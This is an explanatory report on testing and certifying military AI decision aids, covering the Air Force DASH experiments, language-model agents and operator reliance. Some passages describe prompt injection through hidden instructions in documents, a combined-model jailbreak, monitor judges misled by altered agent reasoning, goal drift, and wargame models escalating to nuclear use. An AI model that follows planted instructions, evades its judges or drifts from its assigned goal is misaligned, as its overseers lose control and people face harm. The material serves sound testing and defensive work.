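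Operations provide the most realistic data, but the people affected haven't agreed to take part in a trial. A cautious force could first run the aid in the background and compare its marks with analysts' decisions, without letting anyone act on the marks. Later tests, done while the aid is in service, become part of monitoring.

### Plans without an answer key

An archive can supply the right answer for a listed site, but not for a course of action, because the rejected alternatives are never carried out. Software engineers use the term "test oracle problem" for the lack of a reliable standard for correct behaviour. Testers of planning software can ask experts to judge the plans, run them in a simulation or check them against rules.

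Expert judgment is hard to rely on because experts disagree. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) tested CADET, a program that expands a commander's outline into a detailed army plan. They recruited nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, and prepared 20 plans, half made by human staff and half with CADET's help. They disguised some plans from each group to look like the other kind. Each judge graded four plans from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning typical current quality, without knowing how they were made.

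The plans made with CADET received an average grade of 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that CADET worked much faster "without loss of quality". That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Nine judges graded four plans each, which gave 36 grades, or about 18 per group. With so few grades and that much scatter, the CADET plans could really have been about 1.5 points worse than the human ones, or 1.1 points better.

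Some judges commented that they disliked CADET's long, detailed tables, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time making them. Those judges were partly grading the use of staff time rather than the plan's chances of success.

Smaller panels provide even weaker evidence. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated answers from three language models on a scale from 1 to 5. On one question, two of the models averaged 4.67 and the third averaged 4.00. That gap is only two rating points in total across the three pilots, so one pilot scoring differently on another day could have closed it.

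Testers can improve a panel by hiding where the plans came from, as Kott and colleagues did, and by having several experts grade every plan. They can also include plans with known, serious faults. If a third of the experts approve a plan that would leave aircraft without fuel, their approval of the other plans is weaker evidence that those plans are sound.

Simulating each plan gives a more consistent score, but errors in the simulation affect every score. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Developers can check a model of a missile's flight against real flights, but they have much less evidence for checking a model of how a brigade reacts to losing its headquarters. Running a simulation ten thousand times would give a very precise estimate of what happens in the simulated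 war, but it would not correct the simulation's errors. Software trained on the same simulation may also learn to exploit those errors.

A rule-checking program can confirm quickly and reliably that each aircraft has enough fuel, each weapon suits its target and no route crosses forbidden airspace. But it finds only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for, so a plan can obey every rule and still be a bad idea.

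A newer option is to have a language model grade the plans or the steps that led to them. Richard and colleagues report that the model's grades can change when testers reword the grading instructions without changing their meaning. They consider model grading better suited to exploring results and picking out cases for review than to certification. A sensible test would probably first use rule checks to remove unworkable plans, then send the rest to a blind panel, with simulation as further evidence.

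### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried AI-generated plans in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for part of battle management, while military operators try them in simulated combat.

In the first experiment, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force said that decisions came seven times as fast with AI, with three times as many valid solutions and errors "on par" with human ones, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the staff used AI on their second attempt, practice may explain part of the improvement.

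The DASH 2 experiment in July 2025 was about choosing a weapon for each target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team running the experiments, told reporters that software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. It was 120 times as fast if measured by the time to deliver a set of plans. The officer directing the project gave a third figure, sixteen-fold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions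 during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

The general also said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He explained in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A busy officer could easily miss such an error, because the aircraft, weapon and target all look reasonable.

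Both official descriptions could be true, since the staff made errors too. But the same error rate does more harm when the software produces far more plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and officials said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 plans would be unworkable, and even at 90%, 30 would be. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours per problem. But the tools ranked their suggestions, so the error rate among the top few matters most, and the Air Force hasn't published it.

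The 6,000 plans also provide less evidence than 6,000 independent plans would. Plans for the same problem share its map, forces and data, so their errors are likely to be related. If the correlation within each problem were 0.2, the multiplier for groups of 300 would be 60.8, and the 6,000 plans would be worth about 99 independent ones.

DASH 3 took place that September and produced the most widely quoted result. Six companies and one military team built tools to generate full courses of action, and American, British and Canadian operators took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software needed less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

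Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force did the scoring itself. Neither this article nor Henley's identifies the scorers, gives their criteria or reveals whether they knew which plans came from software. Both also omit the number of plans, so outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty in the 97% figure. If it came from 100 independent plans with 3 failures, the real failure rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, or nearly 14% if it came from 33 plans with one failure.

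Reporting only the best tool adds to the uncertainty. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with a 90% chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 33 plans. The chance that at least one scored 97% or better by luck would be about two in three. The Air Force could settle this by testing the winning tool on a new set of problems and publishing that score.

The comparison with people was also less even than it looks. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people sometimes forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the 97% tool had reorganised all the data and spreadsheets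 so that its software could read them. The 48% figure therefore comes from stressed people doing unfamiliar work, and shouldn't be taken as the usual quality of a trained staff's plans.

The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, which had caused the known example of a bad plan in DASH 2, so people announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to choose weapons for cloudy days. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about two plans in three would be free of errors.

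The Air Force began linking steps together in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes tools that recommended actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions and generated courses of action. Operators acted as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers fix faults quickly, but it is a poor final test because the evaluators have helped shape the product and the product keeps changing. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way and reported only early signs of faster decisions.

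A later DASH used harder problems with "no perfect answer". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the laboratory's own veteran operators wrote the scenarios. An officer said the framework would let the Air Force move tools to classified networks once an experiment had validated them. The article gives no viability figure, and a certifier would want one from scorers outside the organisation that runs the experiments.

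### Viable plans and success in war

No force carried out any of the DASH plans against a real enemy. A scorer who calls a plan viable is judging that it could work, which doesn't establish that it would work or that it was the best plan available. A tool that always chose the most obvious viable route could score 100% and become easy to ambush once the enemy noticed the pattern.

Some uncertainty about war would remain even after perfect testing. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin. With enough tosses, we can establish that heads comes up half the time, but we still can't predict the next toss. Similarly, a commander can't learn from a thousand simulated battles which road the enemy will take tomorrow. An enemy also learns, so a success rate from last month's battles may no longer hold.

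The DASH figures also don't establish how well a commander and a tool perform together under fire, which requires separate tests with people. Testers could now support a narrower claim about the plans, such as "at least 95% of top-ranked plans break none of the listed rules on fuel, range, timing and weapon choice". They could do so by checking the top-ranked plan for each of 59 independent planning problems and finding no violations.

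## Testing language-model advisers and agents

A test on 59 independent planning problems supports a claim about a planning tool only if the tool behaves in service as it did in the test. That is a fair assumption for a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same input. The assumption is weaker for a language model, whose answers vary between runs, and weaker still for an agent, which chooses its own sources, stores earlier work and may pass tasks to other agents.

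Richard and colleagues examined how much of ordinary test practice still applies given these differences. For each of the 240 practices they had drawn from 26 documents, they asked what it assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups: that testers can specify the system in advance (specifiability), that it stays the same (stability), that tests of its parts indicate how the whole will behave (composability), and that a person can supervise it (supervisability). They argue that agents weaken all eight, and they list ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support, covering every group except supervisability.

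The study relied on public documents and reasoning, and included no operational tests of an agent. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, but chose them through personal contacts. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The study is therefore a good guide to where evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe.

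### Specifying the system in advance

Testers who try one example from each group of similar inputs assume that the examples in a group are alike. In Richard and colleagues' force-allocation scenario, two proposed moves count as unit reassignments, but only one leaves the main attack unscreened.

The danger comes from the combination of unit, task and time, so a list of every unit and data feed wouldn't solve this problem. The same move might be harmless a day later. With 40 units, 10 tasks and 24 possible start times (invented figures), there are 9,600 single moves, and an agent may propose several at once.

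Questions put to a language model can also look alike but need different answers. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, give an example based on a well-known riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother. When the riddle was altered to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model still answered "mother", presumably because it had seen the usual version many times in training. A staff officer's question could similarly resemble a textbook case except for one detail that reverses the answer.

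Testers also can't assume that they know what the system will read. The agent that maintains a shared map for a group of warships decides which sensors to query, so testers lose some control over the experiment. Suppose they jam one ship's radar to see how much the map degrades, and the agent uses allied reports instead, which arrive late. The map gets worse, but the testers can't tell how much of the decline came from the jamming and how much from the delay. They need a record of every source the agent used, and enough repeated runs to compare those that used allied reports with those that didn't.

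An enemy may also hide instructions in a document, and a language model may follow them because it receives both its orders and its reading material as text. Testers can study this safely in a closed environment by planting harmless instructions in some documents and comparing the agent's actions with those in runs on clean copies. They should check the actions as well as the final answer, since an agent could write a normal summary after querying a source it had no reason to open. A low success rate for the planted instructions is only limited evidence of safety, because a real attacker would keep trying new ones. The agent's permissions therefore matter as much as the test result, since a misled agent that can only read is less dangerous than one that can change a target list.

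The remaining assumption in this group is that the system's connections stay fixed. If a country joins a coalition operation and connects its own agent to the shared system, the certified list of components is immediately out of date. The new agent also operates under its country's rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, so this technical update may also change which government is answerable for a recommendation.

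### Stability from run to run

Two headquarters staffs could give the same planning agent the same objective and data and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. The runs might also take different amounts of time, which matters if the commander has an hour to decide. A panel of experts could judge each plan, but they would learn little about the agent's usual output from one plan.

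A low error rate per step is not enough to make an agent reliable, because small errors can accumulate over many steps. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate this for a classifier that inspects an object in 30 image patches. If it gets 5% of patches wrong and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on 78.5% of objects. A 30-step agent could do better or worse than this, because it may correct an early mistake or build every later step on it.

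Test evidence goes out of date as an agent's memory grows, even if its version number stays the same. An agent may also drift from the objective it was given, although testers assume it won't. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their goals under pressure or during long tasks. They found no standard measure that distinguishes this drift from sensible adaptation. For a coordination agent that reorders a force's priorities, testers could build pairs of cases in which one new report justifies a change of priorities and the other, similar in length and tone, is irrelevant. A good agent would change the order only in the first case. Testers could count how often the agent responds correctly, but only for situations in which experts agree on the right response.

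### Combining agents

Engineers usually test components before testing the assembled system, and they expect those results to remain useful. This works if the connections between components are fixed and known. But agents often communicate in ordinary language, so each one's input is whatever the previous one wrote.

In the planning scenario, separate agents work on supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Suppose the supply agent assumes that a brigade will cross a river on Wednesday, while the strike agent assumes Tuesday. Each plan is sound by itself and would pass its own test, but together they leave the brigade without fuel for a day. In a human staff, the supply and strike officers would probably notice the conflict while talking to each other. When software takes over the coordination, that informal check disappears, and people may not realize that it existed.

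A system isn't necessarily safe because each of its parts is, so separate test reports on two models can't establish that they are safe together. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two language models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by using the two together. The attacker chose the combination, so 43% is not an estimate of how often a military planning system would fail.

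### Supervising an agent

A human supervisor is a safeguard only if they understand what the system is doing and have the time and authority to stop it. In the force-allocation scenario, the agent proposes new tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so the supervising officer's workload depends on how fast the agent makes recommendations. The officer has the least time to review each recommendation during the heaviest fighting.

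Approval rates are hard to interpret. An officer who approves 99% of an agent's recommendations may have an excellent agent, or may have stopped reading the recommendations. Testers would learn more from which recommendations the officer rejects and why, especially if the testers had planted some bad ones. Richard and colleagues identify this problem but don't assess remedies, because that would require experiments with human operators and a measured baseline for the agent's own behaviour.

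### Scoring the whole trajectory

To check an agent against process rules, testers need a log of each source it consulted, each tool it used, the settings it chose and the result it received. The rules might require a planning agent to read the current readiness report before assigning a unit, and to stay out of databases unrelated to the task. Richard and colleagues mention two recent benchmarks, TRAJECT-Bench and AgentProcessBench, that score details such as the choice of tool, its settings and the order of steps. This scoring is slow if experts have to label each step.

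Testers should report results for an agent's answers separately from results for the paths it took to reach them. Suppose an agent produces an acceptable plan in 90 of 100 runs but skips the readiness report in 30 of those 90. Those 30 plans are acceptable only because the units happen to be ready. If testers report only "90% success", the certifier can't see this problem. If they also report "60% acceptable plans reached by an acceptable path", the certifier can see that the agent might fail after a battle with heavy losses, when units may not be ready.

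When a run goes wrong, testers can replay it from its log. They feed the agent the recorded responses instead of querying live sources, change one item and see whether the failure disappears. This helps locate a fault, but a replay reproduces only what the log captured, and live sources may respond differently next time.

### Repeating runs

Testers measure ordinary variation by running the same task many times with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory held fixed. An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent runs of a task will succeed five times in a row only 77% of the time. A commander who expects consistent quality from day to day may care more about the second figure.

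Running each problem several times also shows where failures are concentrated. Suppose an agent faces 60 planning problems. It always succeeds on 54 of them and fails half the time on the other six, for an average failure rate of 5%. One run of each problem would produce about three failures, and testers might conclude that three problems were too hard. With ten runs of each, they would almost certainly find all six, and could then look for what the six have in common. But a claim that extends beyond these 60 problems still needs as many independent problems as before, however many times each one is run.

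Testers also need to know how much results normally vary between runs before they can say that one version is better than another. If an old version succeeds in 42 of 50 runs and a new one in 45 of 50 (invented figures), chance alone could easily produce the six-percentage-point difference. This problem is common in research on groups of agents. According to one analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

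### Testing the assembled group

Agents that will work as a group need to be tested as a group, with the same models, tools and lines of communication they will have in service. Richard and colleagues suggest repeating a set of representative scenarios while varying how the agents are arranged and who reports to whom. They cite research in which the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Changing the framework is therefore a reason to test again, even if the models stay the same.

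Testers can also plant faults. They might alter one figure in the supply agent's report, so that a depot appears to have twice as much fuel as it does, and trace how the other agents use the figure. The strike agent may question it, or the coordinating agent may repeat it in a confident summary without citing its source. To choose which faults to plant, testers can start with a published taxonomy of 14 ways groups of agents fail, though it can't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

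A separate checking agent at each handover can catch missing or impossible values, but it is less useful against plausible mistakes, particularly if it uses the same language model as the agent it checks. Suppose two agents replaced the invented site-review aid, and the second rechecked every site that the first marked "confirmed". If each agent missed 5% of changed sites when working alone, the pair would miss only 0.25% of changed sites if their errors were independent, but could still miss 5% if they shared a model and misread the same images. Testers therefore have to measure the pair's miss rate directly. A buyer may get more protection by using a second supplier than by adding another agent from the same supplier.

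### Checking AI judges

Scoring thousands of trajectories takes a lot of expert time, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Some judges that can gather their own evidence have been nearly as reliable as humans on software tasks. But in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task, according to Richard and colleagues.

A judge needs to be tested before a certifier relies on its scores. Experts could label several hundred runs, some with planted violations, and count both the violations the judge misses and the clean runs it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain violations, it would flag 16 of those 20 and 49 clean runs. The apparent violation rate would be 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

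Testers who know both error rates can correct for this. They subtract the judge's 5% false-report rate from 6.5%, then divide by 75%, the difference between its reporting rates for violations and clean runs. This gives an estimated violation rate of 2%. The correction fails if the judge's behaviour shifts. If it began to report 6% of clean runs, the estimate would rise to 3.3% even though the agent had not changed.

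Changing the wording of either the grading instructions or the agent's own output can cause such a shift. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes might exploit this. One precaution is to show the judge only the actions and their results, although some mistakes are visible only in the reasoning.

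### Early wargame experiments

Some of the few published measurements of language models in military roles come from wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues placed models in a conflict among invented nations. Most models escalated, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the escalations as sudden and following no reliable pattern.

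In other work from that period, Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a game about a US–China crisis could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that the models' answers changed with the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models could change their decisions when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. All these models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a list of problems to look for in newer ones.

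### Crises with and without a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which didn't have to match its action.

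Both sides used nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations in 95% of the games. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred much less often. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

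The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for testers. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testers who used only scenarios without deadlines would have considered it the most restrained of the three models. A headquarters nearly always works to a deadline, so a test of an adviser should include several deadlines.

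However, each model took part only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war, but a true rate as high as 19% would be consistent with that record, even if the 14 appearances were independent. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

### The language of the analysis

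In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Touchent ran each of three situations 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When the country was already winning and had no need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 chose one in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs. Five other models chose to launch in most runs in every language.

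In a follow-up test with Claude Sonnet, Touchent kept the English prompt and changed only the language in which the model had to write its analysis. The model launched in 93% of runs when it wrote in English and 37% when it wrote in Japanese. The English figure is surprising because the model had launched in only 40% of runs of the same situation before Touchent added an instruction to write all internal analysis in English. An administrator might add such a line to help auditors without considering it a change to the system. The result suggests that a certificate should cover the exact standing instructions, and that a coalition should test its adviser in every language its staffs will use.

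### Repeated answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI ran by far the largest of these experiments. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, conventional threats, conventional force, nuclear threats and nuclear use.

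Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so some of the variation could come from their order, although they found its effect to be modest. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that another run might give a different answer.

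Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its responses. A certifier therefore needs to examine what a model recommends as well as how consistent its recommendations are.

Recommendations also varied by country. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of recommendations for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might reflect them. But the difference means that results from a scenario with an invented country may not apply to a real one.

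### How artificial are the wargames?

These experiments differ from work in a headquarters in ways that could change the results. Touchent described the decision as part of a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The prompt said that the model's leaders expected to win, it didn't mention civilians, and a launch guaranteed victory. A launch under those rules shows that a model followed the game's instructions, but it is poor evidence that the model would advise a real commander to launch.

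Payne's models acted as national leaders rather than advisers, and nobody reviewed their decisions. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions don't resemble real use and that they had no human answers for comparison. When they offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses and 39% of the others. The models often proposed combining options or attaching conditions, as a human adviser might.

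These objections rule out using the percentages as forecasts. A military system with doctrine, current intelligence and tested instructions might be steadier than a bare model answering a short question, or less steady because it has more sources to consult and more steps in which to go wrong. Nobody can tell which from these studies, and a reassuring wargame result would be just as hard to apply to a military system.

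The experiments are better evidence against suppliers' broad promises. If a supplier claims that its adviser is restrained, the certifier can ask whether it stays restrained under a deadline, in French, for another country and on the fifth run, since each of these conditions changed the answers of at least some models. The supplier's product may do better, but showing this requires a test of the complete product, which Jensen and colleagues also recommend.

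### Claims that testers can support now

The ten claims from Richard and colleagues appear below in plain words, each with evidence that testers could collect and the main gap that would remain.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Tests sampled from a declared role and set of conditions | Nobody can list everything an enemy might do |
| Testers can recognise a bad path behind a good answer | Logs checked against rules on steps and order | Open-ended judgement has no agreed standard |
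| Rules stop dangerous actions | Attempts to break each rule | Broad goals don't translate into precise rules |
| Testers can tell real change from ordinary variation | Repeated runs of a fixed version | Variation in service may be wider |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and controlled changes to memory | Logs show what was involved, not always what was responsible |
| Corrections reach every copy of a wrong fact | A planted error and a later correction | No proven method works within mission time |
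| Tests of single agents remain a guide to the group | Comparison of single-agent and group results | A new member or arrangement reopens the question |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Altered messages and their later effects | Ordinary language has no fixed specification |
| Testers can trace an error through the group | Planted faults | Only known types of fault are covered |
| Harmful group behaviour is unlikely | Tests of the whole group and monitoring | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

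Testers can support limited versions of some of these claims. They can measure how much the behaviour of a fixed version of an agent varies, and check whether it follows specific rules about the steps it takes in a declared set of tasks. They can do the same for a fixed group of agents. Claims about causes, corrections and harmful group behaviour still depend on immature methods, so a certificate shouldn't rely on them.

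Suppose testers evaluate a planning agent with a named model version, fixed instructions, an empty memory and four read-only sources. They run it ten times on each of 59 independent problems, and in every run it reads the current readiness report before assigning units. They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent would skip this step at least once in ten runs on no more than 5% of similar problems. The claim doesn't establish that the plans are good, and it no longer applies if someone adds a fifth source or lets the memory accumulate beyond the tested state.

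Probasco and colleagues described early products that resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. They recommended limiting language models to a defined set of tested tasks, partly because a conversational interface encourages operators to try others. A certifier could approve such a product for summarising readiness reports but not for drafting plans, provided the headquarters could switch off the drafting function.

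## Measuring whether operators rely on it correctly

A staff officer could accept a bad plan from a planning agent, or reject a good one, even if the agent always reads the readiness report before assigning units. The armed force acts on the officer's decision, so a certifier needs error rates for the people and the software working together. For the invented site-review aid, this means testing the aid, its screen, the analysts and their procedure as one system.

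### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definition of trust in automation comes from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, who treat it as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can see whether an analyst acts on a mark or overrules it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. The aid is trustworthy for its task if it meets its error limits under the stated conditions, whatever its users think of it.

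An analyst with 47 flags to clear before the end of a shift may follow an aid she considers poor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured reliance directly and note evidence that trust ratings don't reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to trained imagery analysts.

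### Four rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and an operator can accept or reject it. The labels below come from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

To turn these counts into rates, a tester divides the first row by the number of times the advice was right and the second row by the number of times it was wrong. Each row then adds up to 100%, so a certificate needs only one limit per row. It might require analysts to accept at least 95% of correct flags and to reject at least 80% of wrong "confirmed" marks (invented figures). As with the aid's own error limits, both are needed, because an analyst who rejects everything never shows automation bias but also rejects every correct flag.

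An approval rate combines analysts' responses to correct and incorrect marks. At the limits of its certificate, the invented aid marks about 353 sites "confirmed" on an average day, with one wrong mark every two and a half days. An analyst who caught every error would approve 99.9% of the marks, while one who never looked at an image would approve 100%.

People can also agree with a decision aid without relying on it. An analyst who never sees the aid's marks might find 80% of changed sites and wrongly flag 5% of unchanged ones. If her errors are independent of the aid's, she would still agree with it on about 86% of sites.

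Researchers usually deal with this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. When they match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply reached the same conclusion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios based on this scheme:

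- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the first answer, out of those in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

An ideal operator would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If an analyst is initially wrong and the aid is right about 20 sites, and she switches to the aid's answer on 14 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.7. If she is initially right and the aid is wrong about another 10, and she keeps her answer on 9, her relative self-reliance is 0.9.

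However, asking for a first answer changes the analyst's job. An analyst who has already given an answer has studied the image, whereas one who sees the mark straight away may not have. If the aid's screen shows the marks immediately, testers should also test a group that works that way and compare the two groups' final errors.

### What analysts add to the aid, or take away

A simpler test compares the results of people using AI with those of people working alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as an alternative to measuring overreliance itself. In the site-review example, where all the figures are invented, unaided staff find 80% of the 8 changed sites and miss 1.6 a day. The aid alone misses 0.4. If analysts check its "confirmed" marks and catch 30% of the errors, they still miss 0.28 changed sites a day. If they catch only 5%,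 they miss 0.38.

These totals assume that analysts accept every correct flag. Whether they do matters far more than how well they check the "confirmed" marks. Raising the catch rate from 5% to 30% saves 0.1 sites a day, but if analysts dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, 2.3 changed sites stay on the list, which is worse than having no aid. If they catch none of the aid's misses, the team does better than unaided staff only when analysts dismiss fewer than about 16% of correct flags. A certifier with time for only one measurement should probably measure how often analysts dismiss correct flags.

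Analysts are likely to find this hard because most flags are false alarms. People often neglect base rates, giving too little weight to how rare something is. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer scan that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, and physicians often greatly overestimate this figure. Similarly, an analyst who knows that the aid catches 95% of changed sites may expect most flags to be right, although only 16% are. Training should give the expected count in plain numbers, such as "about 47 flags today, of which seven or eight will be real".

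### Putting a human reader first

The headquarters could instead have a human read every entry before the aid does, and re-verify any site that either of them flags. A changed site would then stay on the list only if both missed it. The reader misses 20% of changed sites and the aid misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of the 8 changed sites, or 0.08 a day, which is a fifth of what the aid misses alone.

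At 20 minutes per site, reading all 400 entries would take about 133 hours a day, or 17 analysts on eight-hour shifts, whereas the aid's envelope provides for three. There would also be more false alarms. If the reader wrongly flags 5% of unchanged sites and the aid 10%, one or both will wrongly flag about 57 sites a day, up from 39 with the aid alone. A headquarters might accept this for a short list of sites near schools and hospitals, but is unlikely to accept it for all 400.

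The figure of 0.08 is also too low, because people and software tend to find the same sites difficult. Suppose a tenth of changed sites are hard to recognise from above, and the aid misses 41% of these and 1% of the others, which gives its usual 5% overall. Suppose also that the reader misses 65% of the hard sites and 15% of the others, or 20% overall. Both would then miss about 0.22 sites a day, nearly three times the figure calculated by assuming their errors are independent. In the worst case, the reader misses every site that the aid misses, so the total stays at 0.4 a day despite the 133 hours.

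An operator's errors can also become linked to the aid's over time. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from a program. One version had learned from data with too many dengue cases. That bias made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the program, and it reinforced their own neglect of how rare dengue is. The participants were members of the public recruited online, but the same thing could happen to an analyst who uses one aid for a year and gradually comes to identify schools the way it does.

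A reader who knows that the aid will check the same site may also take less care. If this raised the reader's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the pair would miss 0.16 a day even if their errors were independent. As with two agents, only a direct test of the pair can establish its joint miss rate.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of the ten rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst,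 whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

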